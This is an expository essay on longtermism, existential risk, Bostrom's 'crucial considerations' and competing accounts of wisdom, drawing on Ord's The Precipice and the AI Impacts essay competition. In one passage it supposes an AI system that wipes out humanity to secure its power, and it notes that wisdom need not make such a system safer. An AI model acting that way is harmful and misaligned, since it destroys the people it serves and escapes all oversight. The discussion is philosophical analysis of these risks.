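# Wisdom as recognizing crucial considerations and avoiding irreversible civilizational mistakes

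## Background: longtermism, expected value and lasting mistakes

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care a great deal about outcomes they will not live to see, so they cannot learn from results the way a doctor or a farmer can. Some of them use "wisdom" to mean thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, and they put great weight on it. The everyday word covers much more, including good judgment about marriage, money and old age, which a person can have without knowing whether the world needs faster or slower progress in synthetic biology.

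### The people and the institute

Most of this literature comes from a few overlapping groups. One is the effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, recalls founding the movement with his colleague William MacAskill and others. Ord had been comparing health programs in poor countries. One analysis showed that if a donor picked two programs at random and gave each the same sum, one would on average do a hundred times as much good as the other, so the choice of program could matter more than the amount given.

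Longtermists ask a similar question about whole problems, and count the effects on people not yet born. Ord and MacAskill developed longtermism together, and many longtermists are also effective altruists. The rationalists are a looser community centered on the online forum LessWrong. They study how human reasoning goes wrong and how to improve it.

Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford that has since closed. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the institute as an early home of macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale questions and aims matter most for humanity's long-term future. According to the guide, such work is several steps removed from policy, and researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality. Some of it has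 still reached officials. After Ord published a book on threats to humanity's future, the office of the UN Secretary-General invited him to advise on them.

### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. The first will certainly save 100 lives. The second has a 1 percent chance of saving 50,000 lives and a 99 percent chance of saving nobody, so its expected value in lives is

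0.01 × 50,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 500.

By this standard the second project is five times as good, although it will very probably achieve nothing.

An expected value is only as reliable as the list of outcomes used to calculate it. Suppose someone notices that the second project also has a 2 percent chance of killing 50,000 people. Its expected value becomes 500 − 1,000 = −500, so the project that looked best is worse than doing nothing. Estimating the original 1 percent more precisely would not have revealed this. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a 2014 talk in Oxford, Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an argument or fact that overturns a priority in this way. He also remarks that "maximize expected value" is not much use as practical advice, because anyone who tries to apply it to a specific action is nearly as far from an answer as before.

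### Longtermism, existential catastrophe and lock-in

The case for longtermism starts from how long the future may be. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates that humanity is about 200,000 years old, that a typical mammalian species lasts around a million years, and that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion more. On those figures, the future available on Earth alone is about 5,000 times as long as the human past. If some present actions have effects that persist over such a span, those effects could matter more than anything the same actions do in the next few years. A long future is a reason to act differently only if present choices can change it in ways that last.

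An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future, by extinction or otherwise. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. A thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Ord retells, shows why longtermists treat these events as different in kind from other disasters. The thought experiment compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the deaths of the last 1 percent would also end humanity's future. Most people think the first war differs more from peace than from the second war, and this is clearly true of the number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the second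 would kill 80 million more.

In 2002, Bostrom widened the category from extinction to include other permanent losses, such as a collapse of civilization from which nobody ever recovers. The loss must be permanent, so Ord excludes even a new dark age if humanity could eventually emerge from it. Bostrom also includes a future in which civilization spreads across the cosmos and then fails to use what it finds there for anything good, even if nobody in that future ever notices a disaster.

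Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or power arrangements become fixed for a very long time. Ord gives the example of a totalitarian government whose main purpose is to stay in power. It would not need the means to last forever when it took over. Twenty years might be enough to put surveillance in every room of every house. Artificial intelligence that watched the recordings and flagged suspicious behavior might keep the government in power for another hundred years, and technology developed in that century might extend its rule further. Ord says he does not know whether this is possible. Such a regime would be both a lock-in and an existential catastrophe, but a society could also lock in good institutions, and an asteroid could end humanity without locking in any institution.

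### Power and wisdom

The worry connecting these ideas is that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom. In a passage that Ord quotes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that we have become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise." This is also the central diagnosis of Ord's book. He writes that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover, and he is more troubled by this lack of wisdom than by any excess of technology.

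The risk of human extinction from natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is probably far below 1 percent per century. Humans have faced these threats for 2,000 centuries, and at 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord's best guess for total existential risk is about one in a hundred for the twentieth century, after the arrival of nuclear weapons, and about one in six for the present century. If a risk of one in six recurred every century, humanity would have about a 40 percent chance of lasting five centuries and a 16 percent chance of lasting ten.

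Ord says the one-in-six estimate is a personal judgment, and other people may reasonably put the risk much lower. A lower estimate would give humanity more time, but a long future would still require reducing the risk and keeping it low. At one in sixty per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries rises to about 85 percent, but the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is still below 20 percent.

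Ord's main historical case is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American leaders considered invading Cuba and assumed that the Soviet Union would meet a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They did not know that the island held 158 Soviet nuclear warheads, more than 90 of them tactical weapons intended for use against an invasion fleet, or how weak Moscow's control over its forces was. On 27 October an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges as warning shots around the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer consented. On the three other submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to fire it. B-59 also needed the consent of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be on board, and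 he refused.

Given what historians now know, Ord estimates that the crisis had a 10 to 50 percent chance of escalating to nuclear war. He adds that such a war would have been far from certain to end humanity.

The episode is better evidence of power than of a trend in wisdom. A handful of people, most of whom wanted to avoid a war, came close to starting one because they lacked a few facts and could not control their own side. Leaders' errors could do more harm in 1962 than in 1862, but it does not follow that the leaders were less wise. Ord's opening chapter gives striking figures for the growth of power (six years after Hiroshima, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than every explosive of the Second World War) but no comparable measure of wisdom. It also records "substantial improvements in our moral thinking," including recognition of the rights of women, children and minorities,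 and a new concern for animals and the environment. So the claim makes most sense as one about foresight and coordination, since a society can become kinder without getting any better at predicting what its inventions will do.

### Why the order of growth matters

Bostrom had used a similar picture in his 2014 talk, where he compares humanity to a rocket. A rocket is stable on its launch pad and in space, where it can travel for a very long time, but not in mid-air. He suggests that the usual idea of sustainability amounts to telling the pilot to burn just enough fuel to hover. Hovering delays the crash, but perhaps the pilot should burn more fuel to reach escape velocity. He adds that this is not an argument for burning fossil fuels. The comparison rests on his claim that the longer one waits, the more likely humanity is to leave its present condition, either by going extinct or by reaching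 technological maturity.

The comparison works only if hovering is impossible, which Bostrom mostly assumes rather than proves. Ord agrees with him about the destination for an independent reason. A civilization that gave up advanced technology would stay exposed to asteroids and other natural disasters, and the accumulated risk would eventually destroy it.

Bostrom argues that the best possible world needs large amounts of technology, insight (he often says "insight and wisdom") and coordination, but the order in which they grow may also matter. He thinks it might be better to have enough peace and mutual understanding before certain powerful technologies arrive, so that nobody uses them for war, and enough insight that nobody destroys the world with them by accident. His example is superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far beyond human ability, which belongs in a very good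 future but which he says people should develop only after they understand how to build it properly. A civilization that acquired the three in the wrong order might not survive to benefit from them.

Bostrom's division is finer than Ord's, since Ord counts poor coordination as part of humanity's lack of wisdom. The difference mattered in 1962. American planners lacked information, which is a gap in insight. Soviet officers shot down a spy plane against Khrushchev's orders, which is a failure of coordination that better thinking in Moscow might not have prevented.

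Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce existential risk and slowing down those that raise it. It rests on the assumption that people will eventually develop every generally useful technology that is possible, unless civilization collapses. If so, people can't prevent a dangerous invention forever, but they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom tentatively favored faster progress on methods for controlling artificial intelligence and on the biological enhancement of human thinking, and slower progress in nanotechnology, synthetic biology and computer hardware. He argued that faster hardware would bring powerful artificial intelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and would let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing.

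He could not say whether more economic growth would be better or worse. That is a surprising result for a serious attempt at the question, since few governments doubt that growth is good. The policy also depends on sorting technologies correctly, because the efforts of someone who misclassifies one will make matters worse.

### Whether humanity can be wise or foolish

An obvious objection is that calling humanity unwise may be only a figure of speech, because decisions are made by presidents, submarine captains and laboratories, not by humanity as a whole.

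Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, grants that humanity is not a coherent agent and that its members disagree deeply and struggle to act together even when they clearly must. He replies that this is true of every collective agent, yet people still talk sensibly about a company's interests or a country's priorities. He therefore speaks of civilizational virtues and vices, meaning character traits of the whole species. If a million-year species lifespan were scaled to a single human life, humanity would be about sixteen, and a politician planning for the next election would be thinking a few hours ahead. Ord considers a species that plans this way imprudent and impatient, as he would an adolescent who gambled with the rest of their life.

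Ord's comparison with companies proves less than he needs. A company's board or a country's government can reach a decision and enforce most of it, but humanity has no equivalent body. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, is sympathetic to Ord, but he too calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable," because no institution has enough control over what rival states do. He cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as signs that coordinated action is sometimes possible, and thinks humanity might later become a genuine agent.

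Sandberg has a better argument for part of Ord's view. Groups can have good traits that their members lack. Individual scientists are biased and fallible, but the routines of science slowly remove mistakes, so the community can be more truthful than its members. Markets are a harder case because they may produce general prosperity without anyone aiming at it, and on several philosophical accounts an unintended benefit is not a virtue. If Sandberg is right about science, a civilization's procedures could make it better at avoiding large errors without a world government or every citizen becoming wiser.

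In a passage of *The Precipice* that Sandberg quotes, Ord also allows that civilizational virtues may simply be a useful way to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies. On that reading, calling humanity unwise is shorthand for saying that many people and institutions, between them, do not reliably catch the errors that would matter most. The objection is then much weaker, but the shorthand does not specify who should catch these errors or how. Trial and error will not work where the first error is irreversible. That leaves the question of what it would take for existing people and institutions to get the largest questions right, and whether anyone can plan for that in advance.

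## Wisdom as thinking that avoids large-scale errors

In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, an organization that studies the future of artificial intelligence, ran an essay competition on whether machines could do wise and philosophical thinking. Their working definition of wisdom was something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors." This definition was loose, so the cases they gave with it matter as much as the wording.

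Their model of something smart but not wise is a plan made of clever steps. Each step follows well from the one before, but along the way the planner forgets the original goal and ends up acting against it. Suppose a charity wants to reduce deaths from malaria in remote villages. It needs money, so it looks for publicity. Journalists want to see the work, so the charity moves its nurses to a district near the capital. Every manager could defend their own decision, and donations rise. But the district has little malaria, and more people die in the villages that the nurses left.

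The organizers' second mark of wisdom is noticing that an old ontology (the set of concepts people use to describe a situation) contained a false assumption. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Metals get heavier when they burn, so some chemists decided that phlogiston had negative weight in metals and positive weight elsewhere. The theory's mistake was to assume that burning releases phlogiston at all, so more careful weighing could not have saved it. Unlike the charity's managers, who only had to remember their goal, the chemists had to give up a concept they used in their reasoning.

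"Large-scale" can mean two things. An error can be large because it concerns a high-level part of a plan, such as its purpose, or because its consequences are large. Someone planning a birthday party could make the charity's mistake and do little harm, while a nurse who misplaces a decimal point makes a low-level slip that can kill a patient. Longtermists care mainly about consequences, while the organizers' model case is about position in a plan. The two often go together, since a mistake about the purpose affects every step that depends on it, but a definition that doesn't distinguish them will sometimes classify the same error as both large and small.

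### Luck, inaction and bad aims

"Good at" describes a reliable ability, so someone who avoids disaster by luck does not count as wise. It is hard to tell luck from ability when the errors are rare. A reckless leader who makes ten decisions, each with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, has about a 35 percent chance of getting through all ten. A careful leader who runs a 1 percent risk each time has about a 90 percent chance. If both kinds of leader are equally common, an observer who sees a clean record of ten decisions should be only about 72 percent confident that the leader is careful. If a catastrophe would also kill the observers, they can only ever see clean records.

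Evidence that someone is wise in this sense must therefore come largely from how they reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) reports a related worry, which the philosopher Matt Stichter discusses, that people need feedback to develop a skill but cannot easily find out whether they are getting things right morally.

If wisdom means avoiding large errors, someone who never acts could count as wise unless missed opportunities are also errors. Longtermists have to count them. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which will crash if the pilot just hovers. But once omissions count, an error must be a shortfall from some standard, and the natural standard is the best option the person could reasonably have found. Avoiding large errors then becomes almost the same as making large decisions well. The negative wording may still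 affect behavior, because someone trying to avoid large errors will look for ways a plan could fail, while someone trying to make excellent decisions may just look for a more brilliant plan.

The hardest case is a competent agent with bad aims. A dictator might want only to stay in power, never lose sight of that aim, question his own assumptions and rule for forty years. He would have avoided every large error by his own standards, even though his subjects would judge his whole reign to be one.

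The organizers' definition does not specify which standard to use, though one of their examples supports using the agent's own. They imagine an AI system that wipes out humanity to secure its power and later, on reflection, wishes it had not. They suggest that a wiser system might not have done it. A reader objected that a wiser system with bad goals would be more dangerous, since wisdom and human-centered ethics seemed separate. The organizers agreed that this was a fair point and that wisdom might not straightforwardly increase safety. They invited entrants to work out when wisdom does make a system safer.

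The objection seems right, but how much it matters depends on what causes bad outcomes. In October 1962 most of the leaders involved wanted to avoid a war, so better thinking on either side would probably have made everyone safer, whereas better thinking by the dictator would have made him harder to remove. Wisdom in this sense helps other people when an agent has decent aims or would come to regret what it is about to do, but it doesn't protect them from an agent whose bad aims would survive any amount of reflection.

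### Intelligence and forecasting

The organizers contrast wisdom with intelligence, by which they mean the ability to choose each step well. A more intelligent planner can build a longer chain of steps, but then has more chances to lose track of the purpose. The organizers think that a system's capacity for wisdom could keep pace with its general intelligence or fall behind. Rudolf Laine, one of the entrants, compares the second possibility to industrial food production, which created a surplus of calories but left some people short of nutrients.

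Forecasting skill is closer to wisdom, because avoiding an error requires some idea of what will happen. But forecasters usually answer questions that someone else has chosen, and scoring rules usually give each question the same weight. One common rule, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster answers 99 questions perfectly and gives nuclear war a 1 percent chance in the year that it breaks out. Her score is about 0.01, which is close to perfect. She may even have been right to say 1 percent, but the score does not measure whether she or anyone else saw that this question mattered more than the other 99 together.

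### Stored results and fresh search

Three writers whose entries appear in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* went beyond the organizers' definition and tried to say what kind of thinking wisdom is. Laine's answer depends on a distinction between two ways of solving a problem. In direct optimization, a person or machine facing a situation x estimates on the spot how good each available action y would be, R(x, y), and picks the action with the highest estimate. In amortized optimization, the person or machine has already learned what to do in situations like x, and uses the stored results of past experience and computation to look up or recognize the answer.

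A chess program that explores possible moves optimizes directly, while a neural network that has learned from a huge collection of games and picks a move without exploring alternatives uses amortized optimization. Most real thinking combines the two.

Laine's best example of the second kind is the arrow-making of the Fuegians, an indigenous people of South America. Making an arrow takes 14 steps, 7 tools and 6 materials, and no single person invented the method or could have. He sees the same pattern in experienced researchers, who learn to sense which projects will work. He also sees it in the Kennedy administration, which changed how it handled intelligence and disagreement after its failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Laine defines a wise person as someone who is good at using existing products of optimization, including traditions, tools and ideas, to make new ones.

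Laine argues that this helps with large-scale errors in particular because search becomes unmanageable as plans get longer. With ten options at each of eight steps, there are 100 million possible plans. A planner can discard most of them using rules learned from experience, or think in bigger units, as a government does when it thinks about allies and economies instead of individual army divisions. But knowing how those bigger units behave also takes a lot of history, or a good model tested on history. So larger plans depend more on stored results.

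### Why rapid change weakens stored wisdom

This dependence is a problem when the world is changing quickly. In a slow-moving society, people do well to follow old books, customs and grandparents. In a fast-moving one, parents ask their children how to use a phone. Laine builds a simple model of the change. Let I(t) be the amount of fresh search going on in the world at time t, and let S(t) be the stock of earlier results that are still useful. The stock is the sum of all past search, with the results from each earlier time s weighted by w(t, s), the fraction that is still relevant:

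S(t) = ∫ I(s) · w(t, s) ds, for all s up to t.

When S/I rises, stored results are becoming more important compared with fresh search. When it falls, they are becoming less important. A special case shows what growth does. If fresh search grows at a steady rate g, and old results lose relevance at a steady rate k, the ratio settles at

S/I = 1 / (g + k).

Suppose old results lose 2 percent of their relevance each year. With no growth, the ratio is 50. With 3 percent growth it falls to 20, and with 8 percent growth to 10. Laine warns that the absolute values mean nothing, but the fall is meaningful. The ratio falls because most of the stock comes from earlier periods, when people did less thinking, so it is small relative to current thinking. Rapid change may also make old results go out of date faster. If growth is 8 percent and the loss of relevance rises to 12 percent, the ratio drops to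 5.

The ratio falls but does not go to zero, and in most versions of the model that Laine tries, it eventually levels off. He concludes that fresh search is unlikely to make accumulated wisdom irrelevant, even with fairly radical growth from AI, though he thinks the model is less useful for the period just after a very sudden jump in AI ability.

Individuals can come to depend more on past thinking even while their society as a whole depends on it less. One person does a tiny share of the world's thinking but can draw on most of its results, just as a small country can set up a central bank without repeating everything other countries learned about banking. If thinking grows mostly because the population does, the stock of results available to each person keeps rising compared with what that person can work out alone.

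The blogger Beren, who introduced the terms direct and amortized optimization, expects stored results to become more dominant over time. In *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), he pictures the problems that a civilization has solved as a sphere. Fresh search happens only at the surface, and everything inside can be looked up. A sphere's volume grows faster than its surface area, so the balance shifts toward stored answers as the sphere grows. Beren acknowledges that stored knowledge needs upkeep, since web links break and old formats become unreadable, but he expects better technology to make this upkeep easier.

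Beren and Laine disagree less than they seem to. Beren describes a long accumulation in which most answers keep their value, which corresponds to a low k in the formula above. Laine is more interested in what happens when growth suddenly speeds up. Beren calls the trend highly variable over short periods and speculative.

For large-scale errors, though, the overall balance may not be what matters. Decisions without precedent are at the surface of Beren's sphere, however large the inside is. Laine accepts that AI strategy has few good historical parallels. He suggests working from well-tested models of other things, such as how organizations and economies behave, and using simulations to see where a strategy might lead. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on fresh search, so wisdom as Laine understands it is least available for some of the decisions that longtermists worry about most.

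### When to trust what one has inherited

David Manley, a University of Michigan philosopher who judged the competition, thinks Laine is wrong to associate wisdom with amortized optimization. In comments for AI Impacts on an earlier, bolder version of the essay, he points out that following inherited practices is only sometimes wise. An arrow-maker may follow a traditional method knowing that many generations have improved it and that a new one is unlikely to beat it. Another person may copy a harmful custom out of superstition. Both are using amortized optimization, so that can't be what makes the arrow-maker wise. Manley thinks the difference is that the arrow-maker has a clear reason for relying on the tradition, one that could be stated and checked.

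Selection also doesn't always favor what is good for people. Some ideas spread just because they are good at spreading. Someone who adopts such an idea without thinking about where it came from benefits only by luck.

Laine's example of manioc seems to point the other way. Manioc, or cassava, is a South American root that is slightly poisonous unless people prepare it by a long traditional process. A skeptic might notice that simple boiling seems to work just as well, switch to it to save a lot of time, and fall ill twenty years later without suspecting why. The neighbors who said "that's how we've always done it" were right. Laine denies that they were irrational. They had seen traditions turn out well many times and had perhaps never seen anyone prosper by dropping one, and he thinks it is too much to ask that they also understand the theory of induction.

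But that defense is itself a reason that someone can state and check. People can observe that those who kept to such customs stayed healthy without knowing the chemistry of manioc. Laine himself recommends asking whether inherited results are still relevant and whether the process that produced them would have favored something useful. These are the questions Manley wants people to ask, so Manley has the stronger account of what makes reliance on tradition wise. The manioc case shows instead that a person reasoning openly and carefully can still go wrong by giving too much weight to a short experiment and too little to a long record.

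### Predicting where a way of thinking leads

Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, published by AI Impacts, begins with everyday cases. In one, someone with an early appointment is reading a novel at 1:00 in the morning. One more chapter will take fifteen minutes, which will hardly affect how tired they feel the next day. The same argument is just as good at 1:15, and after more than twenty decisions that each seemed reasonable, they are still awake at 6:40. In the same position a week later, a smart but unwise person makes the same estimate again, while a wise person remembers how this kind of estimate turned out and goes to bed.

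In another case, a pacifist is offered $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 percent more willing to kill. He calculates that he could take ten, still be unwilling to kill anyone, and give $10 million to good causes. But after ten pills, he will be 10 percent more willing to kill when he decides whether to stop. He might then find 20 percent acceptable, and once he reaches 20, he might accept 40.

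Ruthenis finds the same two stages in all his examples. A person first reaches a conclusion that looks right by ordinary rules of thumb, which he calls object-level heuristics. The person then considers the whole class of such conclusions and predicts what usually comes of reasoning that way. Wisdom consists of the meta-level heuristics that make this second prediction. In symbols, an ordinary planning heuristic goes from a desired state of the environment, E, to an action, A, that should bring it about:

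E → A.

A wise heuristic takes that whole way of planning as its input and predicts the state of the environment that will actually result:

(E → A) → E.

Ruthenis calls parts of this formalism shaky. It mainly shows that wise thinking, on his account, is about the reliability of a method. It fits Cotton-Barratt's first mark of wisdom very well, because the reader and the pacifist both make a series of sensible choices that together lead to a result they did not want.

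Ruthenis's account also improves on Laine's in one respect. Ruthenis agrees that people usually store wisdom as habits, hunches and cultural norms, but he holds that with enough effort a person could work it out from scratch, with no practical experience. Manley thinks this helps explain why an early language model, which is made of amortized optimization, is not wise, and why some wise judgments do not come from long tradition. Manley doubts that the account defines wisdom as a whole, and says it describes one characteristic thing that wise people do.

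Every decision belongs to many classes, and a difficulty with the meta-level heuristic is that it does not determine which class to consider. One of Ruthenis's examples is a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. This would save more lives than it took, but if doctors generally did it, frightened people would stay away from hospitals and more would suffer. The surgeon could answer that the relevant class is killings that nobody will ever discover, which would frighten no one. The answer to "what if everyone acted this way?" therefore depends on what "this way" means.

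Ruthenis acknowledges a version of this problem. He says that people overuse the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, and that it is wiser still to recognize when to set it aside. But that takes a higher-level judgment, which could also be mistaken. When a decision has no close precedent, the available classes of similar cases tend to be too broad to help.

Cotton-Barratt's second mark fits less well. Ruthenis treats inventing new ontologies as the core of philosophy and defines it separately, so by that definition the chemists who abandoned phlogiston were doing philosophy. Laine also says that his first account of wisdom mostly leaves out finding the right frame for a problem. This may be because the organizers' definition covers two abilities with little in common. A person could be excellent at remembering what a plan is for and still never question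 the terms everyone uses to describe it.

### Intuition that nobody can check

Oscar Delaney's entry, which AI Impacts summarizes under the title *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, argues against the competition's aim. Delaney thinks wisdom is best understood as intuitive, because it would otherwise differ little from rationality or good thinking. Intuitions are easy to communicate but hard to justify, so people have to accept them on faith. He thinks it very important that humans can check the reasons that early artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most kinds of mental work) gives for its proposals. He therefore argues that developers should prefer systems that reason carefully and openly over systems that give wise-sounding conclusions nobody can examine.

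The practical recommendation does not depend on Delaney's definition of wisdom. Under Cotton-Barratt's definition, a developer who insists on checkable reasons is being wise, because they are trying to avoid a large-scale error. Delaney partly makes this point when he jokes that he has noticed a problematic assumption in the organizers' ontology. Manley recommends reading Delaney's essay alongside Laine's, and shares the worry about trusting insights that seem deep but come without clear reasoning. He and Delaney would build similar machines, but Manley thinks good, legible reasoning is a crucial part of wisdom, while Delaney thinks it is what wisdom lacks.

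Delaney's policy would discard some correct intuitions. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who has a bad feeling about a workplace and can't say why. The wise response is to investigate the feeling rather than dismiss it or simply obey it. The person may discover subtle signs of an unhealthy group that they had learned to recognize without learning what the signs meant. A similar approach could work with a machine's unexplained judgments, provided that people treat them as a reason to look for evidence and not as a substitute for it.

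### Practical wisdom and the psychology of wisdom

These accounts are much narrower than practical wisdom in the Aristotelian tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thought that a person with practical wisdom deliberates well about the good life in general, and that nobody can have it without being good. The competent dictator therefore fails Aristotle's test, although he could pass Laine's and Ruthenis's. Modern philosophers disagree about whether wisdom requires goodness, and Dennis Whitcomb argues that even a deeply evil person could be wise. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives a psychological account that is closer to the competition essays. It describes wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, such as those where values conflict or nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. People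 get possible answers from rules of thumb, many of them passed down by their culture. They then use higher-level strategies to gather missing information, choose between conflicting answers and watch the results to prevent catastrophic actions. This account can accommodate Laine's inherited knowledge and resembles Ruthenis's two stages, but other people matter more in it, because many of the higher-level strategies involve seeking their perspectives, deferring to their expertise or balancing their interests. The paper adds that most psychological models treat concern for others and the common good as central to wisdom. Johnson and colleagues also expect wiser machines to be easier to understand, whereas Delaney expects the reverse.

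### What the size of an error leaves out

Much of what people ordinarily admire as wisdom has little to do with large errors. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money. She draws on her experience to explain why they should compromise now and protect their relationship in the long run. If "large" refers to consequences for the world, her advice prevents only a small error. By that measure, a president with the same judgment would count as very wise, because a president's decisions affect more people. Defining wisdom as the underlying ability, wherever someone uses it, avoids that result, but then the size of the errors no longer defines wisdom.

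Defining wisdom in terms of errors also gives little guidance about what is worth wanting. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists many things that a wise person understands. They include how to recognize and avoid dangers, but also the most important goals of life, when a goal has been sufficiently achieved, and how to cope with unavoidable tragedies. Cotton-Barratt's model planner fails by forgetting a goal. A planner who remembers a trivial goal and pursues it for a lifetime has also missed something, though "error" may not be the right word for it.

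Small errors can also cause large harm. If a badly designed form wastes one hour a year for each of 100 million people, it wastes more than 11,000 years of human time annually, though nobody has made a decision that looks important. Ruthenis's method might catch this error, since he asks what happens when people repeat a decision many times. Someone who thinks carefully only about choices that look important would miss it.

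The narrower sense of wisdom is still useful to longtermists. They have a reason to care more about a mistake that affects billions of people than about a family quarrel, and it is convenient to have a single word for skill at avoiding such large mistakes. But people often can't tell how large an error is until afterward. The American crew that dropped warning charges around the submarine B-59 did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo, so they could not have known how much their decision put at risk.

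## Crucial considerations: arguments that overturn a priority

If the American crew above B-59 had known about the torpedo, they would presumably have dropped no charges, however carefully they had planned where to drop them. For them, the torpedo was what Bostrom calls a crucial consideration. He defines the term informally in two ways in the slides for his 2014 talk. Under the stricter definition, a crucial consideration is one that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts if they took it into account. Under the looser definition, it is an idea or argument that might plausibly reveal the need for a major change of direction or priority, not just a minor adjustment. An argument can meet the looser definition while people are still unsure whether it is correct.

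His example is a hiker crossing a forest with a map and compass. She is carrying a lot of water and wonders how much to pour away to travel faster without running short. She also keeps checking the needle to get a more exact heading. These are ordinary considerations, which might make the journey a little quicker. Then she notices that the compass magnet has come loose, which means the needle could have turned by any amount and all her careful readings are worthless.

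She has learned that her reasons for walking this way were bad, but she still doesn't know which way is north, and she may be heading in the right direction by luck. Similarly, a crucial consideration can remove the support for one plan without supporting another.

### The narrower definition and its fixed standard

Bostrom also gives a narrower definition for use within utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. In this definition, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing a high-level subgoal. A high-level subgoal is a broad aim, such as faster technological progress, that someone pursues because it serves a more basic standard of value.

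In symbols, let G be the subgoal and V(o) the value of an outcome o. The expected value of pursuing G is

EV(G) = Σ P(o | G) × V(o),

where P(o | G) is the probability of o if people pursue G, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Once someone learns a consideration c, this becomes

EV(G | c) = Σ P(o | G, c) × V(o),

and c is crucial if the second figure is radically different from the first. Only the probabilities have changed. V is the same in both lines, because Bostrom assumes that the evaluation standard is fixed.

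He sets no threshold for "radically," and the size of the change is an imperfect guide to its importance. If the expected value of a subgoal falls from 1,000 to 500 and the best alternative is worth 100, the subgoal is still the best option. If it falls from 11 to 9 and the alternative is worth 10, the alternative becomes the better option, but switching gains only 1. The considerations that longtermists worry about both change the expected value greatly and change which option is best.

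The definition fails when the standard of value itself is in question. Suppose a government promotes cheap meat because it counts only human welfare, and its officials then become convinced that animal suffering counts too. They may have already known all the facts about farms, but their standard, V, has changed, which the formula does not allow for. Subtracting the old expected value from the new one would be meaningless, since the two figures measure different things. But the argument about animals is plainly a reason for a major change in farm policy, so a useful concept has to include it. Bostrom accepts this limit. He says that utilitarianism could itself be wrong, and that anyone who wants to leave that question open should go back to the informal definition.

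### Acting on a suspicion

A consideration can change a decision before anyone has confirmed it. As an illustration, take a project that looks worth +10. Its planners think there is a 20 percent chance that an undiscovered fact makes it worth −60. The expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−60) = 8 − 12 = −4,

so they should not go ahead if doing nothing is worth 0. The project is still probably a good one. The planners would break even if the chance of the bad fact were one in seven, or about 14 percent.

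They might do better to investigate. If they could find out for certain before deciding, they would go ahead in the good case and stop in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. An investigation would be worth up to 8, which is most of what the project first seemed to be worth. Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* similarly describes the search for such considerations as a way to get the most valuable information out of research. But the calculation needs a probability and a size for the hidden fact, and we have neither for considerations that no one can yet describe.

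### The history of the term

Effective altruists often associate the term "crucial consideration" with Bostrom's 2014 talk, but he had used it earlier. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Crucial consideration* traces the concept to *Technological revolutions*, his 2007 chapter in a book on nanotechnology. The chapter is about how hard it is to judge a technological revolution in its early stages, when its long-term effects are unpredictable and it may reshape culture and perhaps even human nature. In a passage quoted in the entry, Bostrom writes, "Perhaps around the corner lurks some crucial consideration that we have ignored." He fears that people who gave it due weight would find that their efforts so far had been irrelevant or had pushed in the wrong direction.

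### *Astronomical Waste*: from haste to safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), published four years before that chapter, is one of the clearest examples. It starts from the observation that stars are burning fuel that nobody uses. An advanced civilization could use this energy to support people with good lives, so every year that humanity delays spreading into space reduces the number of such lives it can support.

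To estimate the loss, he considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). On one estimate, a civilization with very advanced technology could get 10^42 computer operations per second from each star. The human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second. If computers can simulate minds, the supercluster could support

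10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives. A century contains about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

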